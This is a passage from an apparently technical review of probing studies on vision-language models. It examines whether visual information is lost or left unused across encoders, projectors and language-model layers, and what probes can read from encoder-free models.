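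That final drop can't explain the wrong answers, because the model generates its answer from the last token in the sequence, and no later step uses the last layer's outputs at the image tokens. With the encoder trained on ImageNet labels, art style became easier to decode in the later layers, yet only 53% of the model's answers were correct.

Liu and colleagues examined the values of the image tokens in LLaVA-OneVision. In an attention step, a token's value is the information it passes on to other tokens, and words in the question can get information about the picture only through these values. Matching object parts by similarity scored 36.9 with the projector's output and 46.1 with the best values inside the language model. Liu and colleagues selected those values from all layers and attention heads, which inflates the second score a little, but the result is still evidence against a general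 loss of information.

Some information became harder to read before it reached the language model. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder started as SigLIP and was trained further with the rest of the model. The original SigLIP scored 41.6 on the same matching task and beat the projector's output on all six tasks Liu and colleagues tried. On three segmentation tasks, even the best scores from inside the language model were below the original SigLIP's. Training the parts together may have made the encoder lose some spatial detail.

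Results for charts suggest a larger loss. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) made scatter plots with up to 16 points, each with its own combination of shape and colour. They trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of particular points, such as the red square, and tested them on combinations of coordinates missing from the training data. The probes were 100% accurate on the encoders of all three models in the study.

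Inside the language models, the results differed:

- In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In Llama 3.2, whose language model reads the encoder's features through separate attention steps, accuracy rose gradually but never reached the encoder's level.
- In InternVL3, accuracy stayed fairly high.

InternVL3 was also the best at listing the coordinates of every point, with nearly perfect accuracy even for crowded plots, where the other two models fell to about 20%. This is what we would expect if the loss inside the language model caused the errors, but it is suggestive at most, because there are only three models and they differ in many ways.

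Tartaglini and colleagues then gave the models the correct coordinates in text. This substantially improved Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision on simple tasks such as finding a distance or an average, so their arithmetic was not the main problem. On tasks about the overall pattern of many points, such as judging a correlation, the coordinates made the answers worse, so reading off every point is evidently a poor way to answer such questions.

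The chart results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the same LLaVA-OneVision model refined visual information. But Liu and colleagues looked for the best attention head and compared features by similarity, while Tartaglini and colleagues used a linear probe to recover exact coordinates from each layer. A language model could make object parts easier to match while making coordinates harder to recover with a linear probe.

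Shkolnikov's results also vary with the property being probed. In Gemma 3, the R² for finger angles fell from 0.505 at the first layer of the language model to 0.181 at the last. Fine-tuning slowed the decline, leaving 0.283 at the last layer. The rotation of rigid objects showed no such loss. A probe inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B did as well as probes on separate encoders, with an R² of about 0.70. The fine-tuned models' accurate answers show that they still have enough usable information about fingers somewhere, even if a linear probe can't recover it from the late layers.

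In all six models they tested on driving scenes, Theodoridis and colleagues could read whether a pedestrian or object was present from activations between the middle of the encoder and the end of the language model. They found no single direction in the activations that encoded which way an object faced, although the arrangement of the patches sometimes indicated this at short range. Every property was harder to read at greater distances.

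A vision-language model's wrong answers can be divided into two kinds. In a "perceptual failure", a linear probe can't read the property from the model's activations. In a "cognitive failure", the probe can read it, but the model still answers wrongly. This distinction helps in deciding which part of a model to improve, but the "perceptual failure" label can be wrong if the linear probe misses a property that the activations encode.

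### Does the language model fail to use what it receives?

Fu and colleagues first checked whether better prompts would help. They put one, five or ten vectors in front of the question and trained them on 1,000 examples of each task, keeping the rest of the model frozen. Accuracy rose only slightly, and using more vectors made little further difference, so awkward wording is unlikely to be the main problem.

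They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters in each case. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy the most. It also did the most to correct the preference for certain letters. They measured this preference with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model gives each answer and how often that answer is correct. A model that always answers A when four answers are equally common has a distance of 0.75.

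| Version | Distance on low-level matching | Distance on art style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.494 | 0.259 |
| Encoder fine-tuned | 0.500 | 0.474 |
| Projector fine-tuned | 0.364 | 0.118 |
| Language model fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.071 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. That is plausible, but training the language model could help most even if the original errors arose elsewhere, because it may be the easiest part to teach a new task.

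Their attention maps show that fine-tuning the language model increased its attention to the marked points and their letters, especially in layers 4 to 6. Fine-tuning the encoder or projector had no consistent effect of this kind. The original model may have failed largely because it didn't find the right patches, a step the researchers did by hand for the direct readout. If so, the comparison was unfair partly because the readout was spared the step at which the language model failed. Making the readout find the circles and letters itself would show how much of the gap comes from this step.

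### Answers that reach the last token

A probe can also read the last token of the prompt, from which the model generates its answer. If the correct answer is readable there, the language model has already found the relevant part of the picture and combined it with the question. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida used such probes on yes-or-no questions about documents and simple images in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026). The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B before and after fine-tuning all layers of the language model, with probe scores from the best layer.

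| Questions about | Probe before | Answer before | Probe after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 92.8% | 68.0% | 96.6% | 92.3% |
| The spelling of a word | 79.8% | 54.4% | 84.4% | 68.1% |
| The type of page element | 92.9% | 66.5% | 92.9% | 83.4% |
| Values in a chart | 70.5% | 63.3% | 72.2% | 66.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the probes scored 7 to 26 points higher than the models' answers. Fine-tuning reduced the gap on every task but never closed it. Fine-tuning only some of the layers often worked better than fine-tuning all of them, and the most successful versions always included the middle layers. For questions about page elements, fine-tuning the lower layers and then the middle ones cut the gap to 5 points.

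The way Kawasaki and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates the gap. They removed the 78% of questions that a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had answered correctly. The larger model probably shares some of the smaller one's mistakes, so the selection lowers its score.

Selecting questions that a smaller model got wrong may also help the probe. If the smaller model wrongly answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the correct answer must be "no". A probe trained on such examples could score well by detecting the smaller model's likely answer and reversing it. Repeating the comparison on a random sample of questions would remove this problem.

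### Which way does the arrow point?

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied simple diagrams with five labelled nodes joined by arrows. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, named the colour of node A correctly 95.5% of the time. It gave the correct direction of the arrow between nodes A and B 53.9% of the time, where chance is 50%.

They trained linear probes on individual image tokens at every layer, but the accuracy of the first probes was misleading. A probe for the colour of node A was 100% accurate on some patches because it decoded the colour of whatever node was there. Node A was in the same place in every diagram within a test set, so the colour at that patch was always the right answer, even if the probe had no information about which node was A.

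To prevent this, Yoshida and colleagues added an equal number of training diagrams without node A, or without the edge in question, and labelled them "absent". A red patch could now appear in a diagram labelled either "red" or "absent", so the probe had to detect whether the node was A, and the perfect scores disappeared.

The corrected probes could read the colour and shape of node A near the node, and the number of edges almost everywhere, including in the blank background. Arrow direction was much harder to read. In the encoder, accuracy for properties of edges stayed near the threshold of one divided by the number of possible answers, which is 50% for direction. In the language model, accuracy for most properties rose at the words that named the relevant nodes.

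The evidence that the encoder represents arrow direction is therefore weak. Each layer's score is the highest accuracy any of its patches reached on the test diagrams, and the earlier calculation shows how far luck can raise such a maximum. But the probe could also answer "absent", which was always wrong in the test, so guessing would score below 50% at a typical patch. Without a shuffled-label control that repeats the search for the best patch, it's hard to tell how much of a score just above 50% is due to luck.

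Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes recover. At every patch where a probe beat the threshold, they replaced the activations with an average over all the test diagrams and positions. They compared this with doing the same at an equal number of random patches. Late in the encoder, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than the random one for node shape, and 32.9 points more for edge colour.

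For arrow direction, the difference was at most two points. The model's answers were already close to guessing and could hardly get worse, so this doesn't show that the model ignores the signal. Strengthening the signal and checking whether the answers improve would be more informative.

For edge count, the probes beat the threshold at nearly every patch, so the targeted and random replacements were identical. Targeting only the half of the patches where the probes did better lowered accuracy by 14.9 to 21.7 points more than replacing random patches did, at every tested layer except the last.

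The results on flowcharts were similar. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on arrow direction, while probes beat the threshold for every property. There may be a real gap between what a probe can recover and what the model answers, but the probe scores are too close to the threshold to show that the model had enough information to answer well.

### Do newer models still show the gap?

Yoshida and colleagues asked three generations of open models the same questions. These scores are for text answers.

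| Property | Chance | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a node | 12.5% | 40.1% | 86.6% | 95.5% |
| Colour of an edge | 12.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 80.6% |
| Whether an edge exists | 50% | 54.4% | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| Direction of an arrow | 50% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| Whether a two-step path exists | 50% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |

Newer models of similar size are far better at the first three questions. Fu and colleagues' near-chance results come from older language models with little training on such tasks, so they are a poor guide to how current models would do. But newer models have hardly improved on the two questions that depend on following arrows.

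Results on charts are similarly mixed. InternVL3 reads coordinates almost perfectly, which earlier models could not do, yet it scored 0% when counting 16 points. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on 100,000 examples from their chart tasks. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% for Llama 3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. Lack of training on these tasks therefore explains much of the failure on charts, but perhaps not all.

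Probing requires access to a model's activations, so these studies all use open models, the largest of which has 34 billion parameters. They can't show whether the strongest proprietary models of 2026 also fail questions that a readout of their encoders would answer.

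## Is there a separate perceptual stage to read from?

Some image models process each object before they compare objects, but there is little evidence that any layer holds a finished description of the picture. Researchers often assume such a description exists when they probe an image encoder to learn what a larger model has perceived. The assumption combines three claims:

- Perception ends at some layer.
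- Its result doesn't depend on the question the model has to answer.
- Later parts of the model get their information about the picture by reading that result.

Some of these claims can be true without the others. For example, an encoder that never receives the question produces the same image features for every question, but later layers may still do much of the visual processing. If all three claims held, a probe at the right layer could recover everything the model had extracted from the picture, and any remaining errors would be errors of reasoning.

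### From Marr to the visual cortex

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described seeing as a series of representations, each computed from the one before. The primal sketch records edges and other changes in brightness. The 2½D sketch records the distance and orientation of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position. A 3D model describes the objects' shapes independently of viewpoint. El Banani and colleagues probed for depth and surface orientation, which is much the same content as Marr's 2½D sketch.

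*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) connected this tradition to linear readouts. It treats each view of a face as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the face turns or moves, the point travels over a curved surface. In the retina, the surfaces for two faces don't touch, but they are so tangled that no flat boundary can separate them. The information needed to tell the faces apart is therefore present, but a linear readout can't extract it. The visual areas between the retina and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) gradually untangle the surfaces.

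Their main evidence came from recordings of about 200 IT neurons in monkeys. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from these neurons' activity within 300 milliseconds, despite changes in position and size. Nonlinear classifiers did little better. The same classifiers failed on a simulated population of the same size from V1, an early visual area, so the success depended on how IT represents objects and not just on the classifiers.

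In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) measured human performance on 64 object recognition tests and found that weighted sums of inferior temporal (IT) firing rates predicted it accurately. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) had already found that features from artificial networks were about as good as IT activity for recognising objects.

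This work supports the idea that the brain has a readable representation of objects, but not that perception ends at a particular point. DiCarlo and Cox limit their account to what the brain can recognise in a single glimpse, and they say the line between representation and decision is largely a matter of terminology. In their view, a good IT code keeps an object's pose, position and size as well as its identity, so different readouts can recover different properties from the same activity.

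In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found hundreds of images that primates recognise better than feedforward networks do. Activity passes through each layer of these networks once, whereas the brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or between neurons in the same area. Object identity became decodable from inferior temporal cortex (IT) about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for easier ones. Feedforward networks predicted about 50% of the variance in IT's earliest response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, when object identity became decodable for many of the hard images. What a probe can recover from IT therefore depends on when researchers record the activity.

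Other studies also find a role for recurrence. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) reports that people need it to recognise partly hidden objects. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combines brain scans with electrical recordings in people and finds that recurrent activity changes the features in an object-processing area from medium to high complexity. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) points out that every feedforward connection in this pathway has at least one other connection alongside it, so a one-way series of stages poorly describes the whole system.

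### Objects first, comparisons later

The best evidence for a perceptual stage in an image model comes from Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*. They fine-tuned vision transformers on two tasks with simple coloured shapes. In the discrimination task, the model judges whether two objects match in both shape and colour. In the relational task, it judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. CLIP and DINOv2 models reached at least 97% test accuracy on both tasks.

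For each attention head, the researchers measured the share of attention from an object's patches that went to patches outside that object. In the first half of CLIP's 12 layers, most heads kept attention within objects, with a peak at layer 3. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task and layer 5 in the relational task. In the relational task, attention between the two pairs peaked later still, so the steps came in the order in which a person might program them.

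To find out what the early layers produce, they searched for directions in the features that carry only colour or only shape. Let h be the features of an object in one picture and g the features of an object in another. The intervention replaces h with

h′ = h + P(g − h),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the directions found for, say, colour. Suppose a picture shows a red circle and a blue circle, so the answer is "different". Giving the blue circle the colour component of a red object should change the answer to "same", but only if the edit leaves its shape alone.

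These swaps worked for both colour and shape in the early layers, but did no better than chance from layer 5 onwards. The early layers therefore seem to store the two properties separately, and later layers no longer seem to depend on the object tokens for them. However, the search chooses directions that change the answer, so it could in principle find some that the model doesn't normally use.

Lepori and colleagues also gave objects colours and shapes that don't exist, by inserting new vectors along the directions they had found. Sums of two real vectors worked well, blends of two worked somewhat, and random vectors failed. The comparison can therefore work without memorised objects, but only if its input resembles what the early layers normally produce.

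In the relational task, a linear probe could read almost perfectly, from layer 5 onwards, whether a pair matched. Adding the probe's "different" direction to a matching pair's representation reliably made the model treat the pair as different at layer 5, but not in deeper layers. As in the counting transformer, a probe could still read a property in layers where changing it no longer affected the answer.

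To test whether stages help a model learn, the researchers also trained transformers from scratch, with and without two extra objectives. One rewarded the model for storing shape and colour in separate halves of the features. The other rewarded attention within objects in early layers and between objects in later ones. The table shows accuracy on test images, first for familiar combinations of shape and colour and then for new ones.

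| Extra objective | Discrimination task | Relational task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% / 76.0% | 50.1% / 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% / 86.1% | 54.4% / 54.1% |
| Staged attention | 93.9% / 92.3% | 50.1% / 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% / 77.4% |

Either objective alone was enough for the easier task, but the relational task required both. This shows that stages can help a model without pretraining, but not that every successful model needs them.

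The boundary between the stages isn't sharp. Attention between objects rises steadily through the same early layers where attention within objects is strongest. Some models show no transition, including one trained from scratch on the discrimination task and a DINO model fine-tuned on the relational task.

The test images also made the early layers' task unusually easy, because each object fitted inside one patch or exactly four, which left little grouping of patches to do. The researchers found similar stages on realistic rendered scenes, but they fine-tuned each model to answer a single question, so we can't tell from their results whether the early layers would produce the same features for a different question. It's also debatable whether comparing two shapes comes after perception, since people can often just see that two things match.

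### What depends on the question?

The question usually can't affect the encoder's features or the image tokens inside the language model, but perception may not be complete there. To be ready for any question about whether two objects match, an encoder would have to compare all 190 pairs in a picture of 20 objects, whereas a model that makes the comparison after receiving the question needs to compare only one pair.

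Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, looked for stages inside the language model. They gave photographs of dogs to LLaVA-1.5 and asked whether each one showed an animal. They trained a linear probe at each of the language model's 32 layers to identify the dog's breed from the last token of the prompt. They then tested the same probes with different prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the breed probes |
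|---|---|
| "Picture" for "image", or "feature" for "show" | Little change in layers 1–4, a fall in layers 5–13, then recovery |
| "Plane" for "animal" | Accuracy stays low in later layers |
| An answer of 1 or 0 instead of yes or no | Accuracy rises from layer 12 to 15, then falls |

Yu and Lee infer four stages: taking in the picture (layers 1–4), combining it with the wording (5–11), reasoning (12–15) and formatting the answer (16 onwards). They found the same order in Qwen2-VL, but with fewer layers for taking in the picture and more for reasoning.

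These labels go beyond the evidence. Deciding whether a picture shows an animal doesn't require identifying the breed, so a breed probe doesn't track the model's reasoning about that question. A fall in accuracy shows only that the features changed in a way that made a probe trained on one prompt less accurate. A probe trained on several prompts might read the breed accurately throughout. The stability of layers 1–4 could also mean that too little information from the picture had reached the last token for the wording to matter.

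The experiment does show that the wording of the question affects how visual information is represented at the token from which the model answers. A probe trained at that token with one question may fail with another, even for the same picture.

### Questions that combine several judgments

*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested whether four recent models could combine visual judgments that they can make separately. The models, two sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, had to answer without reasoning first.

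| Question | Guessing | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the marked object? | 25% | 98.0–99.9% |
| Which side has more dots? | 50% | 72.4–86.5% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 25% | 89.5–100% |
| What is the full shape of a partly hidden object? | 25% | 72.9–81.4% |
| Which side has more red circles, when shapes are partly hidden? | 50% | 52.0–66.5% |

Each model's average score over the first four questions was between 87.2% and 91.4%. On the last question, which combines the other skills, the models averaged 58.6%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in combining the judgments.

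However, the combined question also requires the model to perceive many more shapes. Each side has 8 to 12 partly hidden shapes, so the model may have to identify up to 24. When shown only one such shape, the models misidentified it about a fifth of the time. Asking about one marked shape in the crowded pictures would show how much of the drop comes from misperceived shapes.

The models also picked up some information that the low score doesn't reflect. The test pictures came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and the models got both right in 21.0% of pairs. Together with the accuracy of 58.6%, this implies that they gave the same answer to both pictures in about 75% of pairs, assuming that every response named a side. When the two answers differed, both were right about 85% of the time. Gemma-4-12B got both pictures right in 15 of 100 pairs and both wrong in none. These models clearly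 detected a relevant signal, but it was usually too weak to overcome a preference for one side or the influence of features that the two pictures share.

Reasoning before answering raised average accuracy to 75.5% and the share of pairs with both answers correct to 61.8%. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy fell slightly, but 42% of its runs hit the length limit before producing an answer.

Xu and colleagues trained linear probes at five points, from just before the reasoning to just before the answer, to see when the answer became available. They also cut the reasoning short at each point and made the model choose a side. Neither method was consistently accurate across the models before reasoning, but both were accurate for all four by the last token of the reasoning.

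The answer to a purely visual question can therefore become decodable long after the encoder has finished. The model may still be perceiving, returning to the image tokens to examine each shape, or it may only be combining information it took in at the start. Late probes may also be detecting a conclusion the model has already written down. Blocking attention to the image tokens once reasoning has begun would help distinguish these explanations.

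They also tested how the models use the image tokens for the four simpler questions, by replacing all the image tokens in one run with those from a paired picture. In early and middle layers, this moved the scores towards the paired picture's answer. That is expected in early layers, where replacing every image token is almost the same as showing the other picture. The result at the last layer they tested is more informative. The effect became less consistent there, although probes could still read some of the properties in late layers. By then, the information needed for the answer had probably already passed to the rest of the model. Some of these tests used as few as 18 pairs.

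### Does reasoning in text lose the picture?

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models that perceive first and reason afterwards lose visual details that reasoning in text cannot restore. They cite Marr for the idea that people reason while they perceive, although he is better known for the series of stages described earlier.

Their argument divides the loss between the encoder and the projector. Let z be the encoder's features, z_ideal the features that the task requires, and z_rec the best reconstruction of z from the projector's output. By the triangle inequality,

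‖z_ideal − z_rec‖ ≤ ‖z_ideal − z‖ + ‖z − z_rec‖.

The first term on the right is what the encoder misses, and the second is what the projector loses. Gao and colleagues argue that the projector favours what is easy to put into words, so it moves pictures close together when they have the same meaning but different geometry. The language model then can't tell them apart.

If the projector gave two pictures exactly the same output, no later step could distinguish them, but a later step may still distinguish outputs that are only close together. For example, multiplying every feature by 0.01 moves all pictures closer together, and multiplying by 100 undoes this without loss. The inequality also only sets an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that there must be one.

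The language model also receives the picture as continuous vectors rather than words, and can attend to them at every step of its reasoning. The researchers accept that this partly provides the repeated visual access they want. Fu and colleagues found that their readouts still worked after the projector, even for matching exact points in a scene, which is further evidence against a general loss there.

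Gao and colleagues support their argument with a test of pictures that are hard to describe in words, including text hidden in the large-scale layout of a scene, distorted 3D characters and the dot patterns used to test for colour blindness. Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, scored close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Part trained | Hidden text | Distorted characters | Colour-blindness patterns |
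|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Projector | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Whole model | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

Training only the encoder was enough, with the projector and language model frozen. This suggests that the encoder, not the projector, was the problem, since the frozen parts could evidently use the information once the encoder supplied it in a suitable form. It also suggests that a model that perceives first and reasons afterwards can pass these tests. The improvement didn't carry over to tasks with a different visual style. The researchers take this failure as a sign that a new architecture is needed, but training on a narrow set of pictures could also explain it.

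Shrinking the hidden-text pictures also raised accuracy, without any training. At a smaller size, the hidden letters look more like ordinary text, so the encoder may recognise them more easily. Gao and colleagues instead see this as evidence that the model relies on coarse meaning.

Their claim is more convincing when limited to the idea that a single encoding of a picture can leave out details needed to answer a particular question. In *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B first drew a box around the object named in the question, then answered using both the full picture and an enlarged crop. This raised its accuracy on questions about small objects in large pictures from 82.7% to 88.5%. The same procedure lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 67.0%, because its boxes rarely contained the right object.

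### Scoring perception and reasoning separately

Some evaluations try to divide a model's errors between perception and reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from example pictures and apply it to a new one. The model first describes each picture separately, then uses the descriptions to solve the puzzle.

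| Puzzle set | Model | Pictures only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% on ACRE when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions instead, fairly close to GPT-4o's own 93.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck and attribute the gains from a model's own descriptions entirely to better perception.

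That conclusion is too strong. According to the paper's formula, the solver received the pictures along with the descriptions, so the second step didn't isolate reasoning. A model that improves by using its own descriptions must already have been able to perceive what it described. It may have improved because it could examine one picture at a time, was told to look for features such as objects, colours and shapes, or had more text to work with. Deciding which parts of a grid form an object can also be part of solving the puzzle.

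The researchers also read the models' written reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They attributed about 80% of failures to perception. This rule inflates perception's share of failures because perception always comes first. If perception and reasoning each failed independently on 60% of puzzles, the model would fail on 84% of puzzles. The rule would attribute 71% of those failures (60/84) to perception, although both steps are equally unreliable.

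In their tests on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. So about half of the eliminated perception errors became reasoning errors, and the rest became correct answers.

Ding and colleagues add a third possibility, that a model perceives something but doesn't use it. They measure perception by asking the model to draw a box around every relevant object, and reasoning by replacing the picture with a written description. To measure use, they take pairs of pictures that differ by an edit and calculate

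USE = P(answers differ | boxes differ).

For example, one picture shows a pig and another shows the same pig with an extra leg. The model may draw an extra box but still answer that the pig has four legs. On pairs like this, where the edit contradicts what the models have learned, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer in only 10.9% of the pairs where its boxes changed, and InternVL3.5-8B in 24.6%. When the edit removed an object, the rates were 92.2% and 78.0%. Putting the model's boxes into the prompt raised the first two rates to 60.9% and 62.3%.

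A cruder test, replacing the picture with a plain grey one, would have missed this failure. It changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers to the counting questions, but the picture also prompts the model to give the familiar number. Removing that prompt could change the answers even if the model doesn't count what the picture shows.

The measure of use assumes that the boxes a model draws for one prompt show what it perceives when it answers another. But the model might locate each leg separately only when the prompt asks for boxes. Its wrong count would then come from skipping that step, rather than from ignoring what it had perceived.

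Boxes can also underestimate what a model perceives. When InternVL3.5-8B received the pictures at higher resolution, it drew correct boxes for only 2.1% of the questions about small objects, yet it answered 69.6% of those questions correctly, compared with 35.1% without a picture. It must often have seen the object without being able to give its coordinates, but the scheme classes these answers as "right without seeing".

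Written descriptions miss information too. Reasoning step by step, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.5% on geometry problems when it worked from the picture and 60.3% when it worked from its own description of the picture. The researchers had asked for every number and label in the figure, but the description still left out something the model could get from the picture once it had a problem to solve.

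## What can be read when a model has no image encoder?

Probes still work on a model without an image encoder, but no component's output marks where perception might end, so researchers have to choose which layers and tokens to read. The results can depend heavily on that choice. So far, researchers have recovered legible text from the early image tokens of such models. They have also recovered object categories, but less accurately than from dedicated encoders.

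### How a picture enters the language model

An encoder-free model feeds image patches almost directly into the language model. The main example is Gemma 4 12B, one of the four models that Xu and colleagues tested on combined visual questions. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most other Gemma 4 models use a frozen image encoder with 150 or 550 million parameters. The 12B model replaces the larger encoder with a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters.

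The model cuts the picture into patches 48 pixels wide, so each patch has 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 colour values. Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* (2026) describes the steps that follow. Let x be the values for the patch in row i and column j. The model computes

e = N(N(W N(x)) + rᵢ + cⱼ),

where W is a learned matrix, rᵢ and cⱼ are learned vectors for the row and column, and N rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. The result has 3,840 numbers, the same length as a word vector. After one more linear map, it takes the place of a placeholder in the text, and the language model's 48 layers process patches and words together.

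Google writes in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* that this design "allows the LLM backbone to take over visual processing". Nothing in the formula compares one patch with another, so any representation of a shape that spans several patches has to form in the language model's layers. Taken literally, the first rescaling also makes a plain white patch identical to a plain black one, so the model may lose a little information before its first layer.

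In the earlier *EVEv2*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) started from an existing language model and added a small embedding layer of two convolutions, which gives one token for every 32 × 32 pixels. They also gave each layer of the language model a second set of weights for image tokens, initially copied from the text weights. Image tokens can still attend to text tokens in every layer. They trained the embedding layer first, then the image weights with the text weights frozen, and finally the whole model.

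### Which layer counts as the visual output?

Researchers studying ordinary vision-language models can organise their results by component. For example, *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) trains the same kind of segmentation probe at every layer of the encoder, the projector and the language model to find where accuracy falls or recovers. Researchers can also probe every layer of Gemma 4 12B, but because it has no image encoder, they get a single curve that isn't divided by component.

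One possible landmark for where to read a model is the fusion boundary, which *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the first layer where image and text tokens can interact. This layer comes after the whole encoder in a model that has one, but in an encoder-free model it is the language model's first layer, which is far too early to usefully read the result of perception.

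Tokens that can interact don't necessarily do so. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemma 4 12B and in Inkling-Small, an encoder-free model from Thinking Machines. In Gemma's usual layout, text comes before the picture, so the image tokens can attend to it. The researchers gave the models 797 photographs with no caption, the correct caption or captions from other photographs, and measured how similar the image features were across these conditions. In Gemma, the similarity stayed close to its maximum of 1 until layer 12, then fell quickly.

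The results for wrong captions are weaker than they look because Harwath and colleagues averaged the features over 60 wrong captions per photograph, which cancels out much of any one caption's effect. The results for correct captions don't have this problem. But the similarity measure depends mostly on the directions in which features vary most, so it could miss a small change that matters to the output.

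In a second experiment, Harwath and colleagues measured the effect on answers, using 1,142 questions that each require both a picture and a sound recording. They ran the question, picture and recording separately through the first layers, then together through the rest. When they joined the three at any point up to about layer 12, accuracy stayed near its normal level, 40.4% for Gemma and 43.8% for Inkling. With later joins, Gemma's accuracy fell to the 25% expected from guessing, and Inkling's to about 37%.

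Gemma's first 12 layers can therefore process the picture without the question, at least for this test. Harwath and colleagues call them an implicit encoder, which is a reasonable name for layers that treat each kind of input separately. But perception may not end at layer 12, because later layers could still process the picture using the question.

They also used Gemma's early layers as an ordinary image encoder. The table compares its best early layer with two small dedicated encoders on some of the ten tasks. The average also includes two tasks that score how well the features group similar images.

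| Task | Gemma 4 12B, layer 10 | SigLIP 2, base | DINOv2, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | 83.2% | 86.4% | 81.7% |
| Tumours in tissue images | 72.7% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| Traffic signs | 48.1% | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 53.7% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Average of ten tasks | 58.4 | 73.6 | 70.1 |

Gemma is competitive on satellite and tissue images but about 40 points behind on breeds. Harwath and colleagues searched only the first 12 layers, and breed could become easier to read in the other 36, so the gap doesn't show that the model fails to recognise breeds. They also chose layer 10 using its scores on these same tasks, which slightly favours Gemma.

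Other encoder-free models may do better on categories. *The Scalability of Simplicity* (2025) reports 85.0% on ImageNet for SAIL, a model with seven billion parameters, well ahead of EVEv2 and two similar models.

Comparisons between published models can't isolate the effect of removing the encoder, because the models also differ in size, data and training. Brown and colleagues therefore trained models with and without an encoder from scratch, using the same data sources and total computation. The encoder-free models were worse at answering visual questions, even when the researchers enlarged the language model by 0.4 billion parameters to match the size of the encoder. Adding image-only modules to the language model's early layers worked about as well as using a separate encoder. Models seem to benefit from having weights used only for images, but those weights can be in layers where image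 and text tokens already mix. In such a model, the last layer with image-only weights would be a natural place to probe, although visual processing may continue after it.

### How much of the picture do the early tokens keep?

In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover short text strings from image tokens. They recovered the exact string for 42 of 48 test pages with Gemma 4 and 46 of 48 with Fuyu, neither of which has an image encoder. With three models that have encoders (Qwen3-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-1.5), they could locate the text on the page but recovered none of the strings.

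An early image token in an encoder-free model is close to a reweighted copy of the pixels, so it is especially important to run the same readout on raw pixels for comparison. A probe on pooled tokens could also miss text that the separate tokens contain. When Zhou and colleagues averaged neighbouring tokens in Gemma, they could no longer recover any of the strings.

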